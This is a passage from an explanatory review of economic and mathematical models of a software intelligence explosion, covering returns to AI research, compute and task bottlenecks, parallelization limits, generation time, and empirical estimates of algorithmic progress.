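With a fixed number of human researchers and β above 0, growth is slower than exponential. AI changes this because better technology can add researchers. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI can do all the work of AI research. If a better algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many copies of the AI, there are twice as many researchers. So L = C × A, where C is the compute that runs them, and the equation becomes

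dA/dt = δ (C A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this has the same form as Moravec's equation, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. When A doubles, the additional researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

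The ratio r is useful because people can estimate it before AI takes over any research. In a field where the workforce and the technology both grow steadily, r is the number of times the technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Estimating r for AI requires data on past software progress and on the number of people who produced it.

The table shows three cases. In each, the first doubling after full automation takes six months.

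| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.76 times | 23 months | 25 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times | 45 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 times | 100 months | never |

Small changes in λ and β can postpone the singularity by years or remove it, but they matter much less at the start. At a constant pace, four doublings would take 24 months. They take about 17 months with r at 1.8, 22 months with r at 1.2, and 28 months with r at 0.8. Whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 determines whether there is a singularity in the strict sense, but it has little effect on the first two years. The speed of progress when the loop starts may matter more.

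### The jump and the feedback

Eth and Davidson argue in their 2025 report for Forethought that a company able to automate AI research could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then jump to a much faster pace, even if it accelerated no further. Whether it kept accelerating would depend on r. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and conclude that r is probably above 1.

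They also consider two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training a new generation of models can take months. They reply that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the compute needed for a given experiment or training run, so the same chips could run more experiments and each training run could finish sooner. These savings ease the obstacles only as long as they keep up with the growing demand for experiments.

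A more basic problem is that the equation treats every improvement as if it added researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that the equation therefore models a "labour explosion", in which the number of workers grows but their intelligence does not. Ord sees this model as something like a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to become smarter.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, worries about the opposite error of assuming that only the number of researchers matters. If that were true, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher.

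Tadepalli therefore models two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. Each has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which holds up the research, while improving only capability spreads the same compute over more and more tasks.

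Tadepalli's central estimates, based on recent trends, are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The rate at which efficiency improves accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. The model counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, so a shortage of chips for training or experiments could still prevent an explosion that the model allows.

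### How much progress in how little time

An r above 1 doesn't say how big an explosion would be. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks. Three inputs matter most:

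- **Initial speed-up.** Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster than it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research effort.** r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **Distance to the limits of software.** Training can become more efficient by another 6 to 16 factors of ten, equal to about 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

A less important fourth input sets how strongly r affects the pace. The simulation repeatedly doubles the level of software. After each doubling, it uses r to calculate how long the next one takes, then lowers r slightly, so that r reaches zero at the limit.

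Davidson and Houlden drew many combinations of inputs from these ranges. They estimate a probability of about 60% that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into one. A "year of progress" includes the gains from both chips and software at the recent pace. For comparison, they note that about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and about three more separated ChatGPT's first model from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

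They assume that software produced about half of recent progress, so for software alone to deliver three years of overall progress in one year, it must improve six times as fast as before. The median initial speed-up of 8 already exceeds this. At the median, r falls from 1.2 to below 1 after software has covered only a sixth of the distance to its limits. With mid-range values, the acceleration therefore comes mostly from the initial jump, and the feedback mainly has to keep progress from slowing down too soon. Delivering ten years of progress in one requires software to improve 20 times as fast, which usually takes strong feedback and distant limits as well.

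Some readers objected that the model is too elaborate for the evidence behind it. Its inputs do involve a lot of guesswork. For r, Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of about 1.4 from computer vision and make five adjustments, which take it up to 4 and back down to 1.2. Their estimate of the distance to the limits relies partly on a guess that better study material could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient. They give no reason why it could not be 3,000. Running thousands of simulations on such ranges shows what the guesses imply but does not make them more reliable.

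Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers. The calculation is a few lines long, so it is easy to see where each guess matters. Three years of progress is about three factors of ten, well short of even the nearest limit they consider, so the 60% estimate hardly depends on where the limits are. The 20% estimate is less reliable because it depends heavily on them. Both estimates assume full automation, so neither is a forecast that an explosion will happen.

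One variant of the simulation accounts for the time it takes to train new models. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, training runs have to become half as long, so developers use part of their efficiency gains to shorten them. Including training time barely changes the estimates, but the variant assumes that runs can keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates. If software progress became 32 times faster, a three-month training run would have to shrink to less than three days.

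### Generation time

Self-improvement happens in rounds. Researchers find a better method, build a system that uses it, and use that system in the next round of research. In the smooth equations, by contrast, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time and argues that it largely determines what kind of explosion is possible.

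Let T₁ be the length of the first round, T₂ the length of the second, and so on. Ord proves that progress reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- The level of AI passes every finite value if there are enough rounds.

The proof has two cases. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the level stays finite. If the sum is finite, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and the second condition ensures that they raise the level past any value.

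Both conditions must hold. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length is infinite, so there is no singularity, however much each round improves the AI. If each round takes half as long as the last, the total is finite, and the AI's capability grows without limit within that time even if every round adds the same fixed amount. A singularity in the strict sense therefore requires the rounds to shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite.

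Generation time, the length of one round of self-improvement, is different from doubling time, the time the level of AI takes to double. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply the level of AI by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from three months in the first round to about 11 days in the fourth, and the total gain after a year is more than 30,000-fold. If this pattern continues, doubling times shrink towards zero, but the level of AI is still finite on every date because only four rounds fit into each year.

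Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but doing so without changing the model would probably soon stop helping. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the most advanced technology for printing chips takes decades. AI could shorten many of these improvement loops, but each probably has some minimum length.

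With such a floor, growth can still be faster than any exponential if each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last. If that gain stays the same from round to round, growth speeds up while the rounds get shorter, then settles into a new, faster exponential. Ord considers this second pattern quite plausible.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) get a similar result from a different model in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They add a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it for research, and find that any delay, however short, prevents a singularity. Growth can still be extreme. If r is above 1, then in the long run the number of times the AI has improved tenfold is multiplied by r during each delay. With r at 1.2 and a delay of three months, that number grows by about 20% every three months.

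In a version without the delay, Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random times. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the model now gives a range of possible dates for the singularity. Even for someone who knows every constant in the model exactly, this range narrows only in proportion to the time left before the singularity.

The longer the minimum generation time, the more it weakens the singularity hypothesis. In the case where r is 1.8, the smooth equation reaches infinity after 25 months. If each doubling is one round and no round can take less than a month, growth no longer reaches infinity, but the thousandfold gain still arrives after 24 months instead of 23. After that, the AI continues to improve about 4,000-fold per year until something else stops it. A one-month minimum would therefore barely weaken the loose version of the hypothesis.

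By contrast, if no round in the same example could take less than six months, progress would accelerate only if later rounds brought bigger gains. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the stage of post-training in which models practise tasks that a computer can check.

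## How bottlenecks enter the models

### A formula with two inputs

The research equation has a single input, the number of researchers. If automated researchers multiplied a thousandfold and the stock of chips stayed the same, the equation would count all of them as useful, even if most were waiting for a computer on which to test their ideas. Economists usually represent this kind of bottleneck with a formula that has two inputs:

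Y = (a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

For AI research, K is the compute available for experiments, L is cognitive labour, and Y is the pace of software progress. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ (rho) sets how well one can replace the other. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. They call the formula CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution", because σ doesn't change with the amounts of K and L. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), L includes the work of both people and AI systems, so it grows as algorithms improve.

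At ρ = 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes, and enough of one can make up for having none of the other. At ρ = 0, where σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a L^(1−a), known as the Cobb-Douglas form. More labour then brings diminishing gains, but they never run out. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so the labour term disappears and leaves

Y = a^(1/ρ) K

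Unlimited labour therefore raises the pace only to a fixed multiple of K. The table shows the result when a is 0.5, compute stays fixed, and K, L and Y all equal 1 today.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
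| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

### The argument that compute stops the loop

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. On this argument, research depends on experiments, which take compute. Smarter researchers would waste less of it, but only up to a point. After that, progress would slow because new ideas get harder to find and each takes more experiments than the last.

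Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, quantified this argument with an estimate from American manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. It concluded that with complementarity that strong, a software-only loop would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. A σ of 0.7 means a ρ of about −0.4, which Davidson converts into a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

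If ideas keep getting harder to find, any ceiling on research effort rules out a singularity in the strict sense, because once effort can no longer grow, each doubling of software takes longer than the last. For an intelligence explosion in the usual sense, the height of the ceiling matters. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, fitting three years of AI progress into one took a sixfold speed-up in software, and fitting ten years into one took a twentyfold speed-up. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is just under sixfold. At ρ = −0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour is enough for a sixfold speed-up, but a twentyfold speed-up takes about 100,000 times the labour.

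### Why AI research may differ from a factory

Davidson gives several reasons to distrust estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy. Most come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Most also measure effects over a short period, and longer-run estimates tend to put ρ closer to zero. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms with too many workers for their machines can do little with the extra workers at first, but eventually invent methods that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

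Factory data also reflect the effect of hiring more workers, whereas automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one, and their median guess was a factor of six. These are good reasons not to apply an estimate from manufacturing to AI research, but they don't provide a better estimate.

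Davidson also questions what K should measure. If K is the number of experiments instead of the number of chips, then doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles both K and L. Y then doubles whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling rises as the software improves.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs may matter, such as those that use 1% of a company's compute, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though the world can now run far fewer such experiments because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. This suggests that smaller experiments are useful, but the number of AI researchers also grew over those years and may have made up for some of the shortage.

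Davidson also estimates ρ from the ceiling it implies on how much software progress could speed up. If ρ were −0.5, trillions of the best possible researchers, set to work today, could make software improve only four times as fast. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 times implausible and one below 30 doubtful, since such researchers could design better experiments, shrink them, stop failures early and optimise every other part of the work. He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. But the dispute is about how much faster researchers could go with a fixed stock of chips, so this estimate is mostly an informed guess at the answer. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could reasonably defend a low ceiling.

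The formula also assumes only one way to make progress. Developers might instead improve the tools around a model, or have models generate data for training their successors. If some routes need fewer large experiments, researchers can switch to them, so a shortage of compute stops the loop only if it blocks every route.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. He expects compute to have little effect in the early stages, because the curves for ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 stay close together until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table shows them separating sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, the pace is 32 times today's at ρ = 0 but only 10 times at ρ = −0.2, which is still a very large speed-up but about two-thirds smaller because of the compute bottleneck.

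### Which input is scarce today

All of these ceilings assume that compute and labour are equally scarce today. More generally, if 1% more compute would speed up progress by s%, unlimited labour can multiply today's pace by at most s^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is about 6 if s is 0.5, but 56 if s is 0.2 and less than 2 if s is 0.8. An error in s can therefore matter as much as an error in ρ.

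Suppose a company had as many chips as OpenAI but only one researcher, who thinks ten times as slowly as other people. If we assumed that its inputs were in balance, we would conclude, at ρ = −0.4, that hiring brilliant researchers could never make it more than six times faster. That is clearly wrong, because real companies with similar chips are far more than six times as fast as this one would be. The inputs are not in balance, because the lone researcher couldn't use most of the chips. Extra compute would therefore be almost worthless, and s would be close to zero.

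Today's companies, by contrast, pay very high salaries for the best researchers, who keep asking for more compute, so both inputs seem scarce. This makes an s of 0.5 a reasonable starting point, though the true value could easily be somewhat higher or lower.

The history of the field is harder to reconcile with a strongly negative ρ. Compute for experiments has grown much faster than the number of researchers since the early 2010s. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become the bottleneck and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute, but they keep buying more. Sceptics can avoid this problem by defining K as the number of near-frontier experiments, which hasn't grown in the same way, but then their case depends on small experiments being of little use.

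### Tasks that people still do

Besides compute, work that AI can't do may also be a bottleneck. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the CES formula to a long list of tasks, where machines do the automated tasks and people do the others. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited output of some can't make up for a shortage of the rest.

As machines improve, automated products become cheap and take up a shrinking share of spending. Work still done by people improves slowly, so it takes up a growing share and eventually most of it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The standard example is farming, whose productivity rose enormously while its share of the economy fell towards zero.

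The same thing can happen in research. If AI takes over some research tasks and then learns no new ones, progress gets a boost, but in the long run it again depends on the number of human researchers. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. For example, if that fraction is 10%, the number of people per remaining task rises by about 11% a year. This continuing automation permanently raises the growth rate without making growth explosive. With σ below 1, Aghion and colleagues find explosive growth only when machines do all the tasks and ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

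Tadepalli gives the ceiling for AI research in a model of this type. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, L human researchers can produce at most L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), however much AI labour is available. At σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law, which limits the gain to tenfold when AI does 90% of the tasks. At σ = 0.5, the limit is 100-fold when AI does 90% of the tasks and 10,000-fold when it does 99%. The remaining human tasks can therefore limit research severely at one level of automation and hardly at all at a slightly higher level.

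Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same logic to the American economy, with σ at 0.3. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the earlier ceiling, written with σ in place of ρ. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output if σ is 0.5 and less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity at tasks worth a third of the economy, their rough figure for all cognitive work. The gain is still less than 20% if σ is 0.3. The calculation leaves out the benefit of people freed from the automated tasks, who could move into the others.

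Their full model lets automation speed up the discovery of new ideas, which in turn brings more automation. They calibrate it in two ways:

- **AI continues past trends.** Machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business since 1950. Growth accelerates, but income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at constant growth.
- **AI breaks with the past.** Machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

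In both cases, weak links delay the acceleration, and growth explodes only when the last of them disappear. The numbers are less certain than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti call them preliminary, and they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines were doing in each year. In the version of the model that continues past trends, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3% always need people, so a long record of steady growth couldn't show which of the two to expect.

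### Outrunning the bottleneck

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek reach a more dramatic result with a different assumption about σ. Growth in their basic model becomes explosive once AI performs 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research. Automating 8% is enough to double the growth rate. They also find that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

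The 13% figure is based on the assumption that σ is 1, so that enough AI labour can always compensate for slow human tasks. If σ is below 1, each additional AI worker becomes less valuable as the AI workforce grows, and the acceleration can fade. The four economists call this "endogenous dampening" and consider such bottlenecks important. But Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

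In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, with σ at 0.5, additional AI labour keeps its value only if the ratio of automated to human tasks doubles every time AI labour quadruples relative to human labour. If AI does half the tasks at the start, it must do two-thirds of them by the time its labour has grown fourfold, 80% at sixteenfold and 89% at 64-fold. If AI labour grows faster than this schedule allows, or if a few tasks prove hard to automate, additional AI labour becomes less valuable.

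This makes the spread of AI to new tasks as important as growth in the number of AI workers. Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and find that a singularity occurs within six years. The simulation leaves out weak links, so this result is not a forecast for an economy that has them.

### Faster AI and faster economic growth

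AI progress could accelerate without economic growth accelerating as much. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, an AI system's cognitive abilities go to infinity while physical tasks remain essential. The direct effect on output may then be modest. Growth would accelerate comparably only if the system could also make physical work much more productive, and natural laws may prevent that for some tasks. Thermodynamics, for instance, limits the efficiency of power plants. Computers became about 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate.

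Tasks also differ between fields. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Software research happens almost entirely on computers, while cancer research also requires waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. AI might therefore take over every task in software research while most of the economy still depends on people. The slow growth that Charles Jones and Tonetti predict is compatible with a software intelligence explosion, which wouldn't necessarily raise living standards quickly.

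In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its dangers forward. Faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of tasks, but an attacker needs to damage only one link. An AI system that is superhuman at programming and mediocre at everything else might do little for growth but still help someone hack the financial system.

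### How many researchers can work at once

Even with plenty of compute and no human tasks left, a laboratory might be unable to use all its automated researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) notes that a second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first. More researchers help only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results.

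The research equation already allows for duplicated effort through λ. With λ at 0.6, a millionfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only about 4,000-fold. But the equation sets no upper limit, so enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

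AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Each part of a training run needs the results of the previous part, so more chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run requires faster chips or other new technology. A laboratory couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at the same time, because a model with 10 trillion settings has at least 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many even to store.

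Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", which covers the tools and methods that let researchers work side by side. Useful research effort is then whichever is smaller, the effort available or the amount that this technology can coordinate. Trammell thinks the first has usually been the limit in the past. After full automation, there are three possibilities:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The usual models then hold.
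- It improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology the researchers are working on. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

In this model, r above 1 is still necessary for a software intelligence explosion but no longer sufficient. Evidence that software has improved faster than research effort has grown doesn't by itself show that an explosion would occur, because it comes from a time when laboratories were mostly short of researchers.

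*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) gives a small example of the coordination problem. Several AI agents tried to improve the same piece of software in parallel, while an "Advisor" agent proposed separate tasks for them. The experimenters withheld these assignments in three runs, and agents duplicated each other's work in all three. In one run, three agents independently made the same change, and none improved the score. Two others later submitted files identical except for one label. When agents received assignments, they could build on earlier improvements, so better organisation eased the bottleneck at this small scale.

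AI researchers will probably be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs directly. They also presumably won't leave to found a competitor. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI teams are currently much less varied than human ones, though developers may eventually be able to make them more varied.

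Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore bring a large one-time jump in the number who can usefully work together. Further progress would depend on better coordination and on whether individual AI researchers also become more intelligent. Hardly anyone has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. The experiment would show the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

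## What past research data say about returns and compute

### Ideas in other industries

A model can show that r matters, but its value has to be estimated from data. Several groups have recently estimated r for AI by dividing the growth rate of the software by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Economists had already studied industries with much longer records.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, then compared that number with how fast each technology improved. They found that the research behind each doubling of chip density rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, a figure Thorstad uses against Bostrom. Crop yields and medicines showed a similar pattern, and research productivity across the American economy halved about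 every 13 years.

Ideas can get harder to find while r stays above 1, so these results, which sceptics often cite, do not by themselves rule out an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while annual research effort doubled just over four times, which makes r about 5. For the American economy as a whole, r is only about a third. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Bloom and colleagues' spending figures cover equipment as well as people, so r for labour alone would be lower. Even so, an r anywhere near 5 would have been more than enough for an explosion if chips could have done all the work of inventing better chips.

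### Nordhaus's tests

An approaching explosion might also show up in national economic statistics, and the economist William Nordhaus (2015) looked for signs of one in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. He uses "singularity" to mean a boundary beyond which economic growth accelerates sharply, and argues that the key question is how well information can replace conventional inputs.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes one of Nordhaus's simulations. The workforce stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, ever-cheaper computers can replace workers. Capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates, even though the rate of innovation never changes.

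If the economy were on such a path, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be rising towards 100%, but productivity growth was slowing. The data contradicted four of Nordhaus's six predictions, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this to mean not before 2100. The evidence had not changed much by late 2026, when the economist Jason Furman called the signs of American productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

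These tests are good evidence that growth across the whole economy is not yet explosive, but they could miss the start of a software intelligence explosion.

### How fast AI software improves

To estimate r for AI, researchers first need the rate of algorithmic progress. They usually express it as the factor by which the training compute for a given level of performance falls each year. Estimates for language models include:

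- Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found a factor of 3, with a 95% interval that later data widened to between 1.5 and 64.
- Ho, Denain and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put many different tests of AI on a single scale. Their main method gave a factor of 6, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models, and two other methods gave 10 and 20.
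- Aaron Scher (2025) measured how quickly the compute behind a fixed level of capability fell, and found a median factor of 16.
- Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), retrained old and new designs themselves and arrived at 2.23.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and December 2025 studies, reviewed most of this work in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. His best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. He adds that he might give a different guess on another day.

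The estimates vary partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so each estimate depends on few models. The simplest method tracks how much compute successive models needed to reach a given level of capability, but it can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a trend would imply that software improves fivefold every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

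Statistical models avoid such absurdities but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. Almost nobody outside the companies knows how much compute goes into post-training, which produced much of the recent progress. If developers tune their models to do well on tests, progress on those tests will overstate general progress.

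Ho thinks that much of the improvement these studies measure came from better training data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At a factor of 10 a year, the later model's software would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not all that different. One source of better data is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance for 3% of the training compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. If data explains most of the progress, a software explosion would depend on whether AI can keep producing better data.

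### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues offer another explanation. They compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network, at several sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Because the advantage grows with compute, a single invention can look like years of steady progress if companies keep making their training runs bigger.

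Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency at the largest scale between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of 2,700, mostly through the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Everything else multiplied efficiency by only about 2.6, or 9% a year. The experiments suggest that software efficiency more than doubled every year while training runs were growing, but might have improved by only 9% a year if the runs had stayed the same size.

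This matters a great deal for an explosion driven by software alone, because r would be far below 1 if 9% a year were the right figure. But there are good reasons to doubt that figure. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10^23 operations from experiments that used at most 10^18, and they didn't test improvements in data or post-training. Ho notes that models improved considerably in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress comes mainly from scale.

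Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to seek methods that make the most of a fixed amount. Human or AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different methods and find them. Nobody has tested this at anywhere near the scale of a leading company.

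Ho's review gives reasons why r could be higher or lower than past estimates. Many of those estimates assumed that software improves threefold a year. If the true factor is 10, the growth rate roughly doubles, and so does r. But if much of the improvement came from bigger training runs, the estimates of r are too high for predicting progress without them. After the review, Ho thought a software intelligence explosion was somewhat less likely than before. In the Epoch AI essay, he puts the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year at about 15%.

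### Estimates of r for AI

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r in two ways. They first used published papers to measure the growth of research effort in three subfields of AI, and compared it with the pace of software progress in each. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, all above 1, the threshold for acceleration. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last is entirely above 1. An earlier study of computer chess found an r of 0.83.

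The other method uses data from OpenAI since late 2022. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold. With software efficiency tripling every year, r is about 1.3 if only staff count as research effort. But compute was about two-thirds of research spending. When Ho and Whitfill gave compute that weight, research effort grew faster than software efficiency, and r fell to about 0.96.

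A halt in the growth of compute would matter more than this fall. If the inputs combine in the Cobb-Douglas form, where σ is 1, and compute has a weight of two-thirds, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only about 26%, because each researcher has half as much compute. This cuts the effective value of r to a third of its original value. The company figure falls to about 0.3 and the language-model figure to about 0.6, so neither would sustain an explosion. If software actually improves tenfold a year, the figures rise to about 0.7 and 1.3, which puts the language-model estimate back above the threshold.

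Ho and Whitfill put little trust in either method. Counting papers in one subfield misses ideas that come from elsewhere. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision. Data from a company leave out the academic research it draws on. If outside research grew more slowly than research inside the companies, as seems likely, the true r is higher than the company data suggest. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume it was constant.

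Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the research equation applies to an intelligence explosion, which would multiply research effort many times over within a few years. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill conclude that we can't learn much more from historical data and that the field needs experiments. For example, a company could give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and measure how much progress each makes.

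### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to work out how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality multiplies its growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Growth is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as the December 2025 study suggests, reaching that point takes about 17 months. At that rate, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

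The calculation depends on the gap between λ and β as well as on r. A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. λ is supposed to allow for researchers getting in each other's way, and most models don't let it exceed 1. If we halve both λ and β, r stays the same but the gap shrinks, and progress takes about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

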